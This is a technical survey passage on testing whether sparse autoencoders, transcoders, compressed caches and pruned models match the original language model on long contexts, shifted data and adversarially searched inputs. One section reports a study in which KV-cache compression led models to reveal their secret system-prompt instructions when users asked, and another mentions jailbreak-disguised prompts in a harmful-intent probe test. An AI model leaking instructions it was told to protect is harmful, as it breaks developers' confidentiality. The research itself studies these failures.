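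A random sample of one million tokens would contain only about 100 positions from the rarest group, so the tester has to search a large corpus for more and then reweight the groups to get an overall figure. For rare subjects rather than rare tokens, a method from Muhamed and colleagues also suits testing. They started with a small set of physics texts and retrieved similar passages from a general corpus. Retrieving by meaning worked better than by shared words. The test passages must not overlap with those used to train the replacement.

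It also helps to report how many documents each group came from, since positions in one document aren't independent. Land and Bartolo traced several strange tokens in one code model's tokenizer to a single file in the tokenizer's training data that repeated a very long variable name.

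## Testing on long contexts and long generations

Short test passages mostly miss three ways a replacement can diverge from the original on long text. The replacement may have been trained only on short sequences, and even a common token can produce activations unlike those it was trained on when it appears 20,000 tokens into a conversation. Attention can also carry small errors from many earlier positions into the current one. When each model continues its own text, a single different token changes the input to everything after it.

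### Positions beyond the training length

Researchers often train SAEs on short sequences. Gao and colleagues used 64 tokens throughout, even for GPT-4. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 256 tokens in its main experiments, and *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses 512. The longest sequences listed in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) are 2,049 tokens long, which EleutherAI used for its Pythia SAEs. *Llama Scope* (2024) used 1,024 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts about 128,000, so its SAEs were trained on less than 1% of the positions the model can use.

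The harm depends partly on how the original model represents position. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector to the residual stream at each position, so an SAE trained on 128-token sequences never had to reconstruct the vectors for later positions. One public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small has this gap, and on 1,024-token web passages its reconstruction error and added loss rise steeply beyond the training length, especially in the early layers. On fill-in-the-blank questions with 20 sentences of context, GPT-2 small gets 41.9% right, but almost none with an early-layer SAE spliced in. The position vectors missing from the SAE's training probably explain the failure at the very start of the network, but they explain less in later layers, where they make up only a small part of the activation.

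Llama models encode position inside the attention block instead of adding a position vector to the stream, which may be why *Llama Scope* found a milder effect. On 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens, the SAEs' reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active directions rose from 50 to 55. Because the baseline wasn't the early part of the same documents, these increases could come from the different text as well as from position. The comparison also measures only reconstruction, not the spliced model's output.

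Reconstruction error also varies with position within the training length. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), it rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens. It then levelled off after about 100 tokens for SAEs on attention outputs, and more gradually for those on the residual stream. For SAEs on MLP outputs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* drops the first 200 positions of every passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. Short test passages can therefore also make an SAE look more accurate than it is on longer ones.

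*Gemma Scope* also tried to measure added loss by position, but the results were too noisy to show a clear effect. There is little direct evidence about spliced SAEs late in a long context, and even less about transcoders. In the closest result for transcoders, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell in answers thousands of tokens long, but this doesn't separate the effect of position from other causes of error.

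### Errors that attention reads back

An attention block computes a key and a value at every position. To process a new token, it scores that token's query against the keys so far, turns the scores into weights a_j that sum to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values, Σ a_j v_j. Programs store the keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token.

If a splice changes each value v_j by e_j, the block's output changes by Σ a_j e_j, where a_j is the attention weight on position j. With equal weights on 1,000 positions and independent errors of size 1, this sum is about 1/√1000 ≈ 0.03. Any part that all the errors share does not shrink as the context grows. SAE errors are partly systematic, so long contexts average out only their random part.

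Errors in the keys change the weights, and here length makes the model more fragile. Suppose one position holds a needed fact and scores s higher than n other positions, which all tie. Its weight is e^s / (e^s + n). If an error lowers s from 8 to 7, the weight changes as follows:

| Other positions | Weight before the error | Weight after the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 52% |
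| 10,000 | 23% | 10% |

Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured how much rounding errors in the cache matter. They ran Qwen3-0.6B one token at a time, then again with a common speed-up that checks up to four guessed tokens in a single "wide" pass. Both runs used the same weights and differed only in rounding. On 5,253 positions of fixed text, using a wide pass only for the current token changed the top token at 40 positions. Using wide passes only to write the cache changed it at 42, and using them for both changed it at 37.

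Errors also came from much earlier in the text. The speed-up changed 58% of the answers the model generated to 60 prompts. Recomputing the last 16 cache entries whenever the top two tokens were close reduced this to 32%, and recomputing every entry since the start of the answer reduced it to zero.

A tester can use two runs to separate a replacement component's errors in processing the context from its errors in processing the answer. In the first run, the replacement processes the context and the original component processes the answer, so any divergence in the answer must have come through attention to the context. In the second, the original processes the context and the replacement processes the answer. If only the first run diverges more as the context grows, the problem is the errors stored from the context.

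### Replacing attention or compressing the cache

Some replacements change which earlier text the model can use. Sparse attention lets each position attend to only some of the others, such as the last 4,096 tokens. With that limit, a position can attend directly to a fact 3,000 tokens back, but information from 5,000 tokens back can reach it only through positions in between. The test should place facts both within and beyond that limit.

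Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size. In its simplest form, the block updates S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ and returns S_t q_t. If the query equals a stored key k_i of length 1, the result is

v_i + Σ_{j≠i} v_j (k_jᵀ k_i).

The sum is interference from everything else in memory. It is zero for arbitrary values only if all the other keys are perpendicular to k_i, and a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. A tester should therefore vary the number of facts in the context as well as its length, since 20,000 tokens containing one fact may be easier than 2,000 tokens containing 200 facts.

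Cache compression either stores each entry with fewer bits or deletes entries. Felicio included caches stored with fewer bits among the 802 disturbed models, and at a given KL divergence this compression flipped about as many top tokens as compressing the weights did. Deletion can remove a whole instruction. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five deletion methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts adapted from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check. Some kinds of instruction failed much sooner than others. With the StreamingLLM method, Llama 3 almost always obeyed instructions about the language of the answer at low compression, even in prompts with several instructions, but compliance fell quickly as compression increased.

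Chen and colleagues then wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every chat, and compressed only this prompt. Its first part told the model not to reveal its instructions, and its second part gave the model a task. Even at high compression, the models mostly continued to follow the task instruction, but they began to reveal their instructions when a user asked for them. Leakage rose with compression and then fell, because eventually too little of the prompt survived for the model to repeat it. Testing only with no compression and with extreme compression could therefore miss the range where leakage is worst.

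When the task came first and the secrecy instruction second, task performance fell quickly instead, because most of the methods deleted more of whichever instruction came first. K-Norm came closest to deleting evenly but still did badly, apparently because it deleted the wrong entries. Exempting some chosen words from deletion, or spreading the deletions fairly across instructions, reduced leakage with little loss in task performance. Most IFEval prompts are only a few sentences long, so these failures don't require a long context. A tester should therefore check each instruction separately, in more than one order.

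### Reading the same text or writing their own

In the teacher-forced comparison described earlier, both models read the same text at every position. In a free-running comparison, each model continues from its own output. Suppose the spliced model has a 0.1% chance per token of choosing differently, independently at each position. The chance that a 1,000-token answer agrees throughout is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

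If a replacement disagrees with the original on 1 in 1,000 tokens, independently at each token, about 90% of 100-token answers will match exactly, but only 2% of 4,000-token answers will. For 95% of 1,000-token answers to match exactly, the rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. Current transcoders are far from this. Hu and colleagues' best adapters disagree on 9.2% of tokens, and at that rate fewer than 1% of answers would match for even the first 50 tokens.

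This formula somewhat overestimates how often generated answers will differ, because real disagreements cluster. On 60 multiple-choice prompts, Khan and Kumar R found 147 changed tokens in 7,552 teacher-forced positions. If the changes were independent, about 92% of the free-running answers would have differed, but 80% did.

If both models always pick their most likely token, a teacher-forced run over the original's answer also shows where their free-running answers will first differ, because both models have read the same text up to that point. *Divergent Token Metrics* (2023) uses such comparisons to measure the position of the first differing token and the share of tokens that differ.

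For models that sample at random, the KL divergence from the original model's distribution over whole answers to the modified model's equals the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over answers sampled from the original. A mean of 0.05 nats per token therefore adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 tokens, so a per-token tolerance that works for one-line replies may be far too loose for long reports.

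Teacher forcing can't show what happens after the first difference. The spliced model may reach the same conclusion in other words, or it may make a mistake and build on it. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same divergence on mathematics problems, 0.10 nats, and nearly the same flip rate. One copy, pruned by deleting the smallest weights, lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy. The other, pruned with Wanda, a method that also considers the size of each weight's inputs, gained 4.8 points.

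Free-running tests can measure such differences, along with answers that loop, stop early or never stop. They are slower and noisier, and they locate the cause less precisely. A useful intermediate test is to score both models on answers written by the spliced model, since these include passages that the original would rarely write. Some replacements were also trained on little model-written text. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this for chat models by fine-tuning its SAEs on responses that the Gemma models wrote.

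### Different text, same behaviour

Different wording is weak evidence of different behaviour. Khan and Kumar R also checked which option the model named in its answers to multiple-choice science questions. Among 192 pairs of answers that differed in wording but each named an option, the option changed in only 2. The model was small and the answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the result may not hold for long reasoning. They cite other work in which rounding differences changed a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%.

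Their results also show that exact matching can fail even when no part of the model is replaced. Padding the input changed 68% of answers, and running four prompts together changed 69%. A tester should therefore run both models with the same padding, batch size and number of tokens per pass, or even a perfect replacement will appear to change the text.

When two answers diverge, the ratio between the original's top two token probabilities at the first differing token helps identify the cause. In all 296 cases where rounding made two answers diverge, the original's top token was at most about 1.5 times as probable as the runner-up. At the median position, it was more than 20 times as probable. If splicing in the replacement changes the top token despite a ratio that large, rounding is an unlikely explanation.

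The tester should score whatever the claim is about, such as the final number, whether the code passes its tests, or whether the answer obeys each instruction. If the product samples its answers, the baseline is how often two runs of the original model agree. Suppose two samples from the original reach the same final answer 90% of the time, and a sample from the original matches one from the modified model 89% of the time. The replacement has then added very little disagreement, even though the full texts may differ in every pair.

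### Building the stratum

The simplest test pads one question with unrelated text to several lengths. These should include one just below and one well above the replacement's training length, and extend to the longest input that the claim covers. Padding lengthens the input without changing the task, whereas naturally longer tasks are often harder too. For example, longer strings of brackets may have deeper nesting. The original model may also do worse as the padding grows, so the tester should compare both models on the same prompts.

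Each question should depend on a fact or instruction placed early, in the middle or late in the context. Running the question without that fact or instruction shows whether the model could have answered anyway. Testing 100 questions at four lengths and three placements takes 1,200 prompts, but only 100 of the questions are independent. Each combination of length and placement has 100 questions, so finding no flips in one still allows a true flip rate as high as about 3%.

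Conversation tests need a scripted version and a live version. In the scripted version, both models receive the same 20 turns, including the assistant's replies, and the tester measures divergence on the next answer. In the live version, the user's messages stay fixed but each model sees its own earlier replies, so the messages should make sense whatever the assistant said before. If the first turn includes a standing instruction, such as to always answer in French, the tester can check whether each model still follows it at turns 2, 10 and 20.

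The tester should plot divergence against position, using bins that each cover twice as many positions as the last. Every document must be long enough to reach the final bin, or the late bins will contain a different kind of text from the early ones. The first token should have its own bin because of its massive activations. KL divergence suits this plot better than added loss because it usually varies less from token to token.

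The replacement's error could grow with context length even if divergence stays flat across token positions, because later tokens have more context and are often easier to predict. To check for this, the tester can put the same 200-token passage after 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and compare the divergence on that passage alone.

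## Testing on held-out tasks and shifted data

"Held-out" can describe two kinds of test. Held-out examples are new samples from a population the replacement was trained on, such as news articles left out of its training set. A held-out task or population wasn't used to fit the replacement, such as Python code for an SAE trained on news. Agreement on held-out examples shows that the replacement didn't just memorize its training data, but it is little evidence of agreement on Python code. Even a familiar task can contain bad inputs, as the kisses and necklaces were for the IOI circuit.

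Whether a test input is held-out depends on the replacement's training data, which is often much narrower than the original's. For example, a developer may train a model on code, chats and forty languages, and a researcher may then fit an SAE to English web text alone. Code is then held-out data for the SAE, even though the original model was trained on it. On tasks that are new to both, the replacement has to generalize in the same way as the original, including making the same mistakes.

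### Brackets nested deeper than in training

Friedman and colleagues studied this second situation in small Transformers whose training data they controlled completely. The models learned Dyck-(20,10), the set of balanced bracket strings with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 brackets open at once. To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open and match its type. The researchers trained two-layer models, with one attention head per layer, on 200,000 strings. They scored the models only on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from the matching opening brackets.

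The structure of a string is its sequence of openings and closings, whatever the types, so "([])[]" and "{()}()" have the same structure. Each test set had 20,000 strings:

| Test set | What is new | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the bracket types | about 100% |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 tokens | The structure | nearly 100% |
| Unseen structures, over 32 tokens | The structure | nearly 100% |
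| Unseen depth | Nesting beyond 10 levels | about 75% |

In the trained models, the first layer seems to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second seems to use that depth to attend to the correct opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues applied the three simplifications from the opening section to the second layer's attention: a low-rank version computed by singular value decomposition (SVD), clustering, and "one-hot" attention to only the highest-scoring position.

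They compared the two models' attention patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each pattern from the midpoint of the two. It is zero for identical patterns and ln 2 for patterns that don't overlap. They also counted how often both models predicted the same bracket.

The SVD version kept only 4 of the 32 dimensions and matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on seen structures. On unseen structures, it deviated considerably from the original, which was still almost perfect. Clustering showed the same pattern. Someone who tested only on seen structures would conclude that this attention head needs just four dimensions.

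However, the seen-structure set is easier than it sounds. Fifteen pairs of brackets can form about 9.7 million structures, so a random string rarely repeats a training structure unless it is short, and no string in this set was longer than 30 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new structures, and the results almost matched those for long unseen structures. An ordinary random test set would therefore have exposed this gap, and only the depth test uses strings from outside the training distribution.

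On that test, a version with 8 dimensions did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At depths seen in training, both models made similar mistakes, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, probably because one of the strongest directions encodes whether the depth is odd or even, which doesn't separate level 4 from level 6. Beyond depth 10, the two models' mistakes diverged. The vectors for deeper levels may use extra directions that SVD dropped because the training strings hardly varied along them.

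One-hot attention matched the original on every set except unseen depth, where it was slightly more accurate. For example, if the original gives 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, a "(", and 20% to each of three "[" brackets, the "[" type has 60% in total and may win. One-hot attention gives all its attention to the "(" and answers correctly. This improvement is a failure of equivalence, because someone who studied the simplified model would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. The result also shows that a simplification computed without any data can still match the original on one population of inputs but not on another.

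Friedman and colleagues expect that fitting on more varied data would sometimes help, for example if the clustering data included deeper strings. It may not help when the data contain the necessary feature but the model represents it weakly, because SVD keeps the directions with the most variance, and a direction with little variance can still be essential on harder inputs.

### The same test on computer code

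Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that predict the next character of Java functions. The models had four layers with four heads each and were trained on functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers applied SVD to one head at a time and checked whether the modified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The difference was statistically significant (p ≤ 0.005), although the test compared only three trained models. Deeper nesting, the shift that did the most damage in the bracket language, caused no discernible gap in Java, so a tester can't assume that the same factor will matter everywhere. The model may depend less on exact matching in code written by people, because the surrounding text also gives clues about which bracket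 comes next.

The damage also depended on the kind of character. The gap was small for whitespace and Java keywords, and largest for words that had already appeared in the function. For those words, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. This copying requires precise attention to one position, while a keyword is often predictable from the last few characters. A test set for a shifted population should therefore include tasks that require exact copying or matching, and score them separately.

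These models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit at once could produce larger gaps.

### A geometric explanation

A replacement may learn the directions that are strong in its training data, and these can differ from the strong directions in new data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of how far apart the two sets of directions are for SAEs and transcoders.

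Let h be the activation the replacement must reproduce. For any population of inputs, the second-moment matrix is M = E[h hᵀ], the same kind of matrix that determines the error from pruning. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λ for each direction is the average squared size of h along it. The r directions with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace.

Write Π_new for the projection onto the active subspace of the new data, and Π_dec for the projection onto the r strongest directions of the replacement's dictionary. The faithfulness gap is

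Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dec‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are perpendicular.

The projection loss is the average of ‖h − Πh‖² over the new data, or how much of the activations lies outside a subspace. No r-dimensional subspace has a lower loss than the active one, so the extra loss from using the dictionary's subspace is never negative. Lim and colleagues prove that

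½(λ_r − λ_{r+1}) · Δ² ≤ extra projection loss ≤ ½(λ_1 − λ_d) · Δ²,

where the eigenvalues are those of the new data, in descending order, and d is the number of dimensions. They also show that if the dictionary matches the active subspace of its training data exactly, Δ is at most 2‖M_new − M_train‖ divided by the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_train.

A two-dimensional example makes the bound concrete. Let r = 1, and suppose the new activations have an average squared size of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. The best line to project onto is the first axis, which loses only 1. If the dictionary's line is at an angle θ to that axis, then Δ² = 2 sin²θ and the loss is 9 sin²θ + cos²θ:

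| Angle between the lines | Faithfulness gap Δ | Projection loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| 30° | 0.71 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 9.00 | 8.00 |

The upper and lower bounds are equal here, so Δ determines the extra loss exactly. In a real model, the bounds can be very far apart. Suppose r = 64 and the dictionary contains the 65th direction instead of the 64th. Then Δ² = 2, but the extra loss is almost zero if the two eigenvalues are nearly equal. Replacing the first direction with the 65th also gives Δ² = 2, but could lose most of the activation.

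### The gap in language models

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs for one layer each of GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B, then tried them on three kinds of shifted data: web text from after the models' training, financial filings, and prompts designed to induce false statements. With r = 64, the largest possible gap is 11.31. The loss change is the difference in the model's loss after splicing:

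| Replacement | Gap, training text | Gap, newer web text | Gap, filings | Gap, misleading prompts | Loss change, newer web text | Loss change, filings | Loss change, misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 | 0.0281 | 0.0201 | 0.0473 |
| Pythia transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 | 0.0278 | 0.0300 | 0.0354 |
| GPT-2 SAE | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 | 0.0185 | 0.0089 | 0.0406 |
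| Pythia SAE | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 | 0.0216 | 0.0170 | 0.0252 |

For the transcoders, the gap barely rises on newer web text and rises a lot on filings and misleading prompts, as the theory predicts. The SAEs already have a large gap on their own training text, so the assumption that the dictionary matches the training data's active subspace doesn't hold for them. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would typically have a gap of about 10.8. The GPT-2 SAE's gaps on filings and misleading prompts are no better than that, so the measure can barely distinguish one dataset from another for this SAE.

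The gap also predicts the change in loss poorly. For both SAEs, filings have the largest gap and the smallest loss change. On held-out text from its own training corpus, the Pythia SAE changed the loss by 0.0246, more than on the filings. Some of this mismatch may be noise, because Lim and colleagues scored only the last token of 1,000 prompts per dataset. But there is also good reason to expect it, because projection loss leaves out most of what determines behaviour.

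An SAE's encoder first selects which few directions to use, so the SAE does not simply project an activation onto a subspace. On unfamiliar data, the encoder can select badly even if the right directions are available. They usually are, because these dictionaries have 32 times as many directions as the activation has dimensions and normally span the whole space, including everything outside the top 64. Projection loss also weights each direction by its size, whereas a later layer may depend on a small one, as happened in the bracket models. To bound the loss change, Lim and colleagues have to add a separate term for the difference between the projection and the SAE's actual output, and assume that the loss changes smoothly with the activation.

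One of their own experiments shows that alignment guarantees little. They rotated the GPT-2 transcoder's dictionary so that its main subspace matched the one for misleading prompts, which reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0. Before the rotation, removing the 32 most important features lowered the target token's score by 0.74 times as much as removing all the features did. After the rotation, that ratio was only 0.44, so the features that were supposed to explain the prediction mattered less.

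The full method, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, follows the rotation with a regression that refits the dictionary to 2,048 activations from the new data. On GPT-2, this raised the ratio to 0.96 and cut the loss change from 0.0473 to 0.0014, in half a second of computation. On Llama 3.1 8B, the loss change fell much less, from 0.0652 to 0.0602. The GPT-2 result also depends on the amount of data used. The loss change was 0.0121 with 4,096 activations and 0.0018 with 8,192. An adapted replacement is a new replacement, so it needs its own tests on ordinary text, and the dataset used to adapt it no longer counts as held-out.

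### A cheap screen for what to test next

Although the geometry can't replace a behavioural test, it could help a tester decide which of many datasets to try first:

1. Run the original model on about 2,000 prompts of the replacement's training text and of each candidate dataset, and save the activations at the relevant layer.
2. Find the top r directions for the training text.
3. For each candidate, compute the share of the total squared activation that lies outside those directions.
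4. Do the same for a second sample of training text, to see how large the share is without any shift.
5. Start testing with the datasets that exceed this baseline by the most.

In the two-dimensional example, this share is 10% when the lines coincide and 30% when they are 30° apart. The share is a better screening score than Δ because it gives little weight to directions that carry little of the activation. The tester should leave out first tokens and other tokens with massive activations, or compute the share with and without them, because they could make all the datasets look alike.

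The screen doesn't require the replacement or the spliced model, so a tester can run it while drawing up the list of tasks. If the replacement already exists, computing its error on the saved activations takes only slightly more compute and is more directly relevant. Neither number is a good enough reason to skip a dataset. In the results above, a ranking by Δ would have put filings first for both SAEs, although filings changed the loss least.

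### What SAE probes lose under a shift

Further evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to detect some property of the input. Researchers hoped that a probe built on a few SAE features would not rely on accidental patterns in its training data, and so would work better on new data than one built on raw activations.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Of their 113 yes-or-no tasks, eight had a shifted test set of 300 examples. Three of these changed the language of the text, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of tests for grammar and logical entailment. On these sets, logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the SAE probes. The SAE probes also tended to do slightly worse without any shift,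 so the shift doesn't explain the whole gap.

Part of the problem was that the probes used some irrelevant features. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", but one of the eight features selected for it responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that another language model judged most relevant raised the score by 0.024 on shifted data and by 0.052 on the harder entailment test. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. This weakness comes from the probe's training and doesn't show that the SAE reconstructs shifted text badly.

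An experiment at Google DeepMind, reported by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues in 2025, bears more directly on splicing. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and held out whole families of prompts for a shifted test set. They disguised harmful requests with four jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) in the training set and two others in the shifted set. They also varied the harmless prompts that merely looked harmful, using forms such as "how many words are in the following text" for training and "repeat this in capitals" for the shifted test. The 3,850 examples in the shifted set also came from different source datasets.

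Probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect even on the shifted set. A probe on about 20 SAE features did well on held-out examples like the training data but distinctly worse on the shifted set. Fine-tuning the SAE on chats closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, which is what later layers would receive in a spliced model. On shifted data, this probe was also significantly worse than one trained on the raw activation. The SAE therefore seems to discard some information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would have missed most of the effect. These results don't show whether the model's later layers use that information, because a probe can detect things the model doesn't use. Testing that would require splicing in the SAE and checking whether the model's answers change.

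After these results, Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though they still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the two lead researchers of the earlier probing study, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

Other researchers have tried to repair the replacements. FaithfulSAE trains an SAE on text that the model itself generates, and SAEBoost adds a second SAE trained to predict the first one's errors on the new data. Lim and colleagues compared both with simple retraining and found that none of the three was reliable. On misleading prompts, SAEBoost reduced the GPT-2 transcoder's loss change from 0.0473 to 0.0212, while FaithfulSAE raised it to 0.0586. Retraining from scratch on the new data raised it to 0.2763, although the same approach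 worked very well on filings, with a loss change of 0.0015. A replacement trained on data from the right population therefore still needs to be tested on that population.

### Choosing the held-out tasks

The tester should first list all the data used to build the replacement, including calibration samples and any data used to choose between versions. The tester can then choose held-out tasks from those that the claim covers but this data does not.

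It is best to change one factor at a time. If a transcoder trained on English news fails on German legal contracts, the cause could be the language, the subject or the format. Starting from one set of fresh news articles, a tester could build these sets:

| Test set | Changed from the training data |
|---|---|
| The English articles | Nothing |
| The same articles in German | Language |
| The same facts as structured data | Format |
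| English questions about the articles | Task |
| German questions about the articles | Language and task |

The final set checks for failures that appear only when two changes occur together. Length is easy to change by accident. Friedman and colleagues' seen structures were all short, so they divided the unseen structures at 32 tokens to test a change in structure without also changing length.

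Most of the tasks should be ones the original does well, because answers it is uncertain about flip easily. If the original solves a task 95% of the time and the spliced model solves it 60% of the time, the replacement has lost something. The tester should run the deletion check on each task to confirm that the task needs the component. A few tasks that the original consistently fails are also worth including. One-hot attention seemed to improve on the original at deep nesting, and only a comparison with the original's mistakes showed that it was unfaithful.

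Researchers should finalize the list of tasks before they fit the replacement. Otherwise, they may be tempted to drop a task that goes badly or to keep adjusting the sparsity until the replacement passes. A practical approach is to divide the tasks into a development group, which may guide the fitting, and a final group, which nobody runs until the replacement is finished. If a failure in the final group leads to a repair, that task moves to the development group and a new one takes its place.

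The number of tasks limits the claim as much as the number of prompts does. If a tester picks eight tasks at random from a large collection and the replacement passes all of them, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it would fail at most 31% of the collection, however many prompts each task contains. This calculation doesn't apply to hand-picked tasks, which support only a separate claim about each task and whose average result has no clear meaning.

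In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features. A test of one SAE therefore supports a claim only about that SAE. To claim that a training method produces SAEs that survive a shift in the data, the tester has to train several and test each one.

### If every replacement fails somewhere

One could object that this kind of testing is unfair because an SAE is an approximation, and a determined tester will always find some population of inputs on which it fails. We would then learn nothing new from a failure on a held-out task.

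Few claims assert equality on every input, so that objection applies to few of them. If a claim covers strings nested up to 10 levels deep, a failure at depth 12 shows that it can't be extended that far, but doesn't refute it. Biderman and colleagues mention a similar convention in language research, the "Bender Rule", under which researchers should state which languages they studied, because work on English is so often presented as work on language in general. Researchers should likewise state the range of a claim about a replacement, for example "English and German news, up to 2,000 tokens, summaries and factual questions".

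The range should be defined by properties a user can check before relying on the replacement, such as whether a prompt is in German or longer than 2,000 tokens. "Inputs similar to the training data" is too vague to check, and neither Δ nor any other score mentioned here has a proven cutoff at which behaviour starts to differ.

Limiting an equivalence claim to a stated range of inputs can also make a true claim useless for its purpose. The limit doesn't matter to a company that only processes English invoices, if the range covers them. But it matters a great deal to an auditor who studies the replacement to predict what the original will do in unfamiliar situations, because tests on a list of known tasks can't establish equivalence there.

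## Searching for inputs that tell the two apart

Once the list of known tasks runs out, a tester can have a program look for trouble. Given the original model M, the spliced model M′ and a permitted set X of inputs, the program tries to solve

maximize d(x) = KL( M(x) ‖ M′(x) ) over all x in X.

The largest divergence a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case. If the best input found has a divergence of 2 nats, the maximum over X is at least 2 nats and may be much higher. A single input with a divergence above ε therefore refutes a claim that the models stay within ε on every input in X, but not a claim that allows a share δ of exceptions, because a search looks for exceptions on purpose and can't show how common they are.

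If the claim is about a decision, such as which option the model picks, the program still needs a measure that varies smoothly. A yes-or-no measure gives the same score to two prompts where the replacement leaves the decision unchanged, even if it nearly flipped the decision on one of them. The change in the decision's probability is a better measure.

### The permitted set

GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. If X includes every string, a search will probably find strings of under-trained tokens and random punctuation, on which almost any replacement fails. Testing on such strings is fair only if users may send the model anything, including input meant to cause trouble.

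Limiting X to fluent text makes any failure the search finds more relevant to ordinary use. The tester can do this by admitting only text on which the original model's loss is below a limit, such as 4 nats per token. A string that repeats one word also has a low loss, so the tester should read some of the admitted text. For a claim about one task, X can be a template with a list of allowed words for each slot. If the lists are short, as with the 10,000 two-number sums, the tester can run every prompt instead of searching.

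A program must be able to check the rule that defines X, so that nobody has to decide afterwards which failures count.

### From software to image classifiers

Programmers have long used differential testing when nobody knows the correct output for a test input. They run two programs that should do the same job and look for inputs on which the outputs differ. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) calls this a pseudo-oracle, meaning a substitute for a reference that gives the right answer.

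Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied it to neural networks. They took three networks for each of five datasets, which covered handwritten digits, photographs, driving and two kinds of malware. Starting from an input that all three networks put in class c, they picked one network j and repeatedly adjusted the input to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x),

where the sum runs over the other networks, F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and f_n(x) is the output of some neuron that no test input has activated yet. The first two terms push one network away from c while holding the others there, and the last one rewards variety.

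The program could make only changes that kept the inputs realistic. In most of the image experiments, it could only brighten or darken the whole picture. For Android malware, it could only add entries to an app's manifest file, so that the app still worked. From 2,000 starting inputs, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements, depending on the network.

In one run on digits, the variety term reduced the number of disagreements found from 871 to 776, but the inputs differed more from their starting points. Pei and colleagues accepted the lower count because tiny changes to one image that causes a disagreement can produce any number of others with the same cause. A tester should likewise group distinguishing inputs by apparent cause before counting them.

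Their networks differed a lot, whereas a spliced model may be very close to the original. To see how closeness affects the search, they compared a small digit classifier with slightly altered versions of itself:

| Difference between the two networks | Average steps to the first disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | none within 1,000 |
| 1 of 60,000 training images | none within 1,000 |
| 100 training images | 616 |
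| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 1 filter per convolutional layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per convolutional layer | 19 |

The results look exactly the same for an identical pair and for a pair that differed by one training image. A search that finds no distinguishing input may have stopped too early.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) is designed to find inputs on which a network and its quantized version disagree. The two networks' class boundaries nearly coincide, so these inputs lie in a thin region near a boundary. The search starts with 1,000 noisy copies of an image and scores each by the gap between the network's scores for its top two classes. It then combines and mutates the copies, favouring small gaps, until the two networks disagree. It needs the networks' output scores but no gradients.

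The tool's developers gave it 100 starting images per network and two minutes per image. When they rounded a random 1% of the weights from 32 to 16 bits, the tool found a disagreement for 82% to 95% of the images. When they rounded half or all of the weights, it found one for every image. On the same pairs of original and rounded networks, DeepXplore succeeded for 0% to 21% of the images. The developers were testing their own tool, and DeepXplore spends part of its effort on activating new neurons, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain easily.

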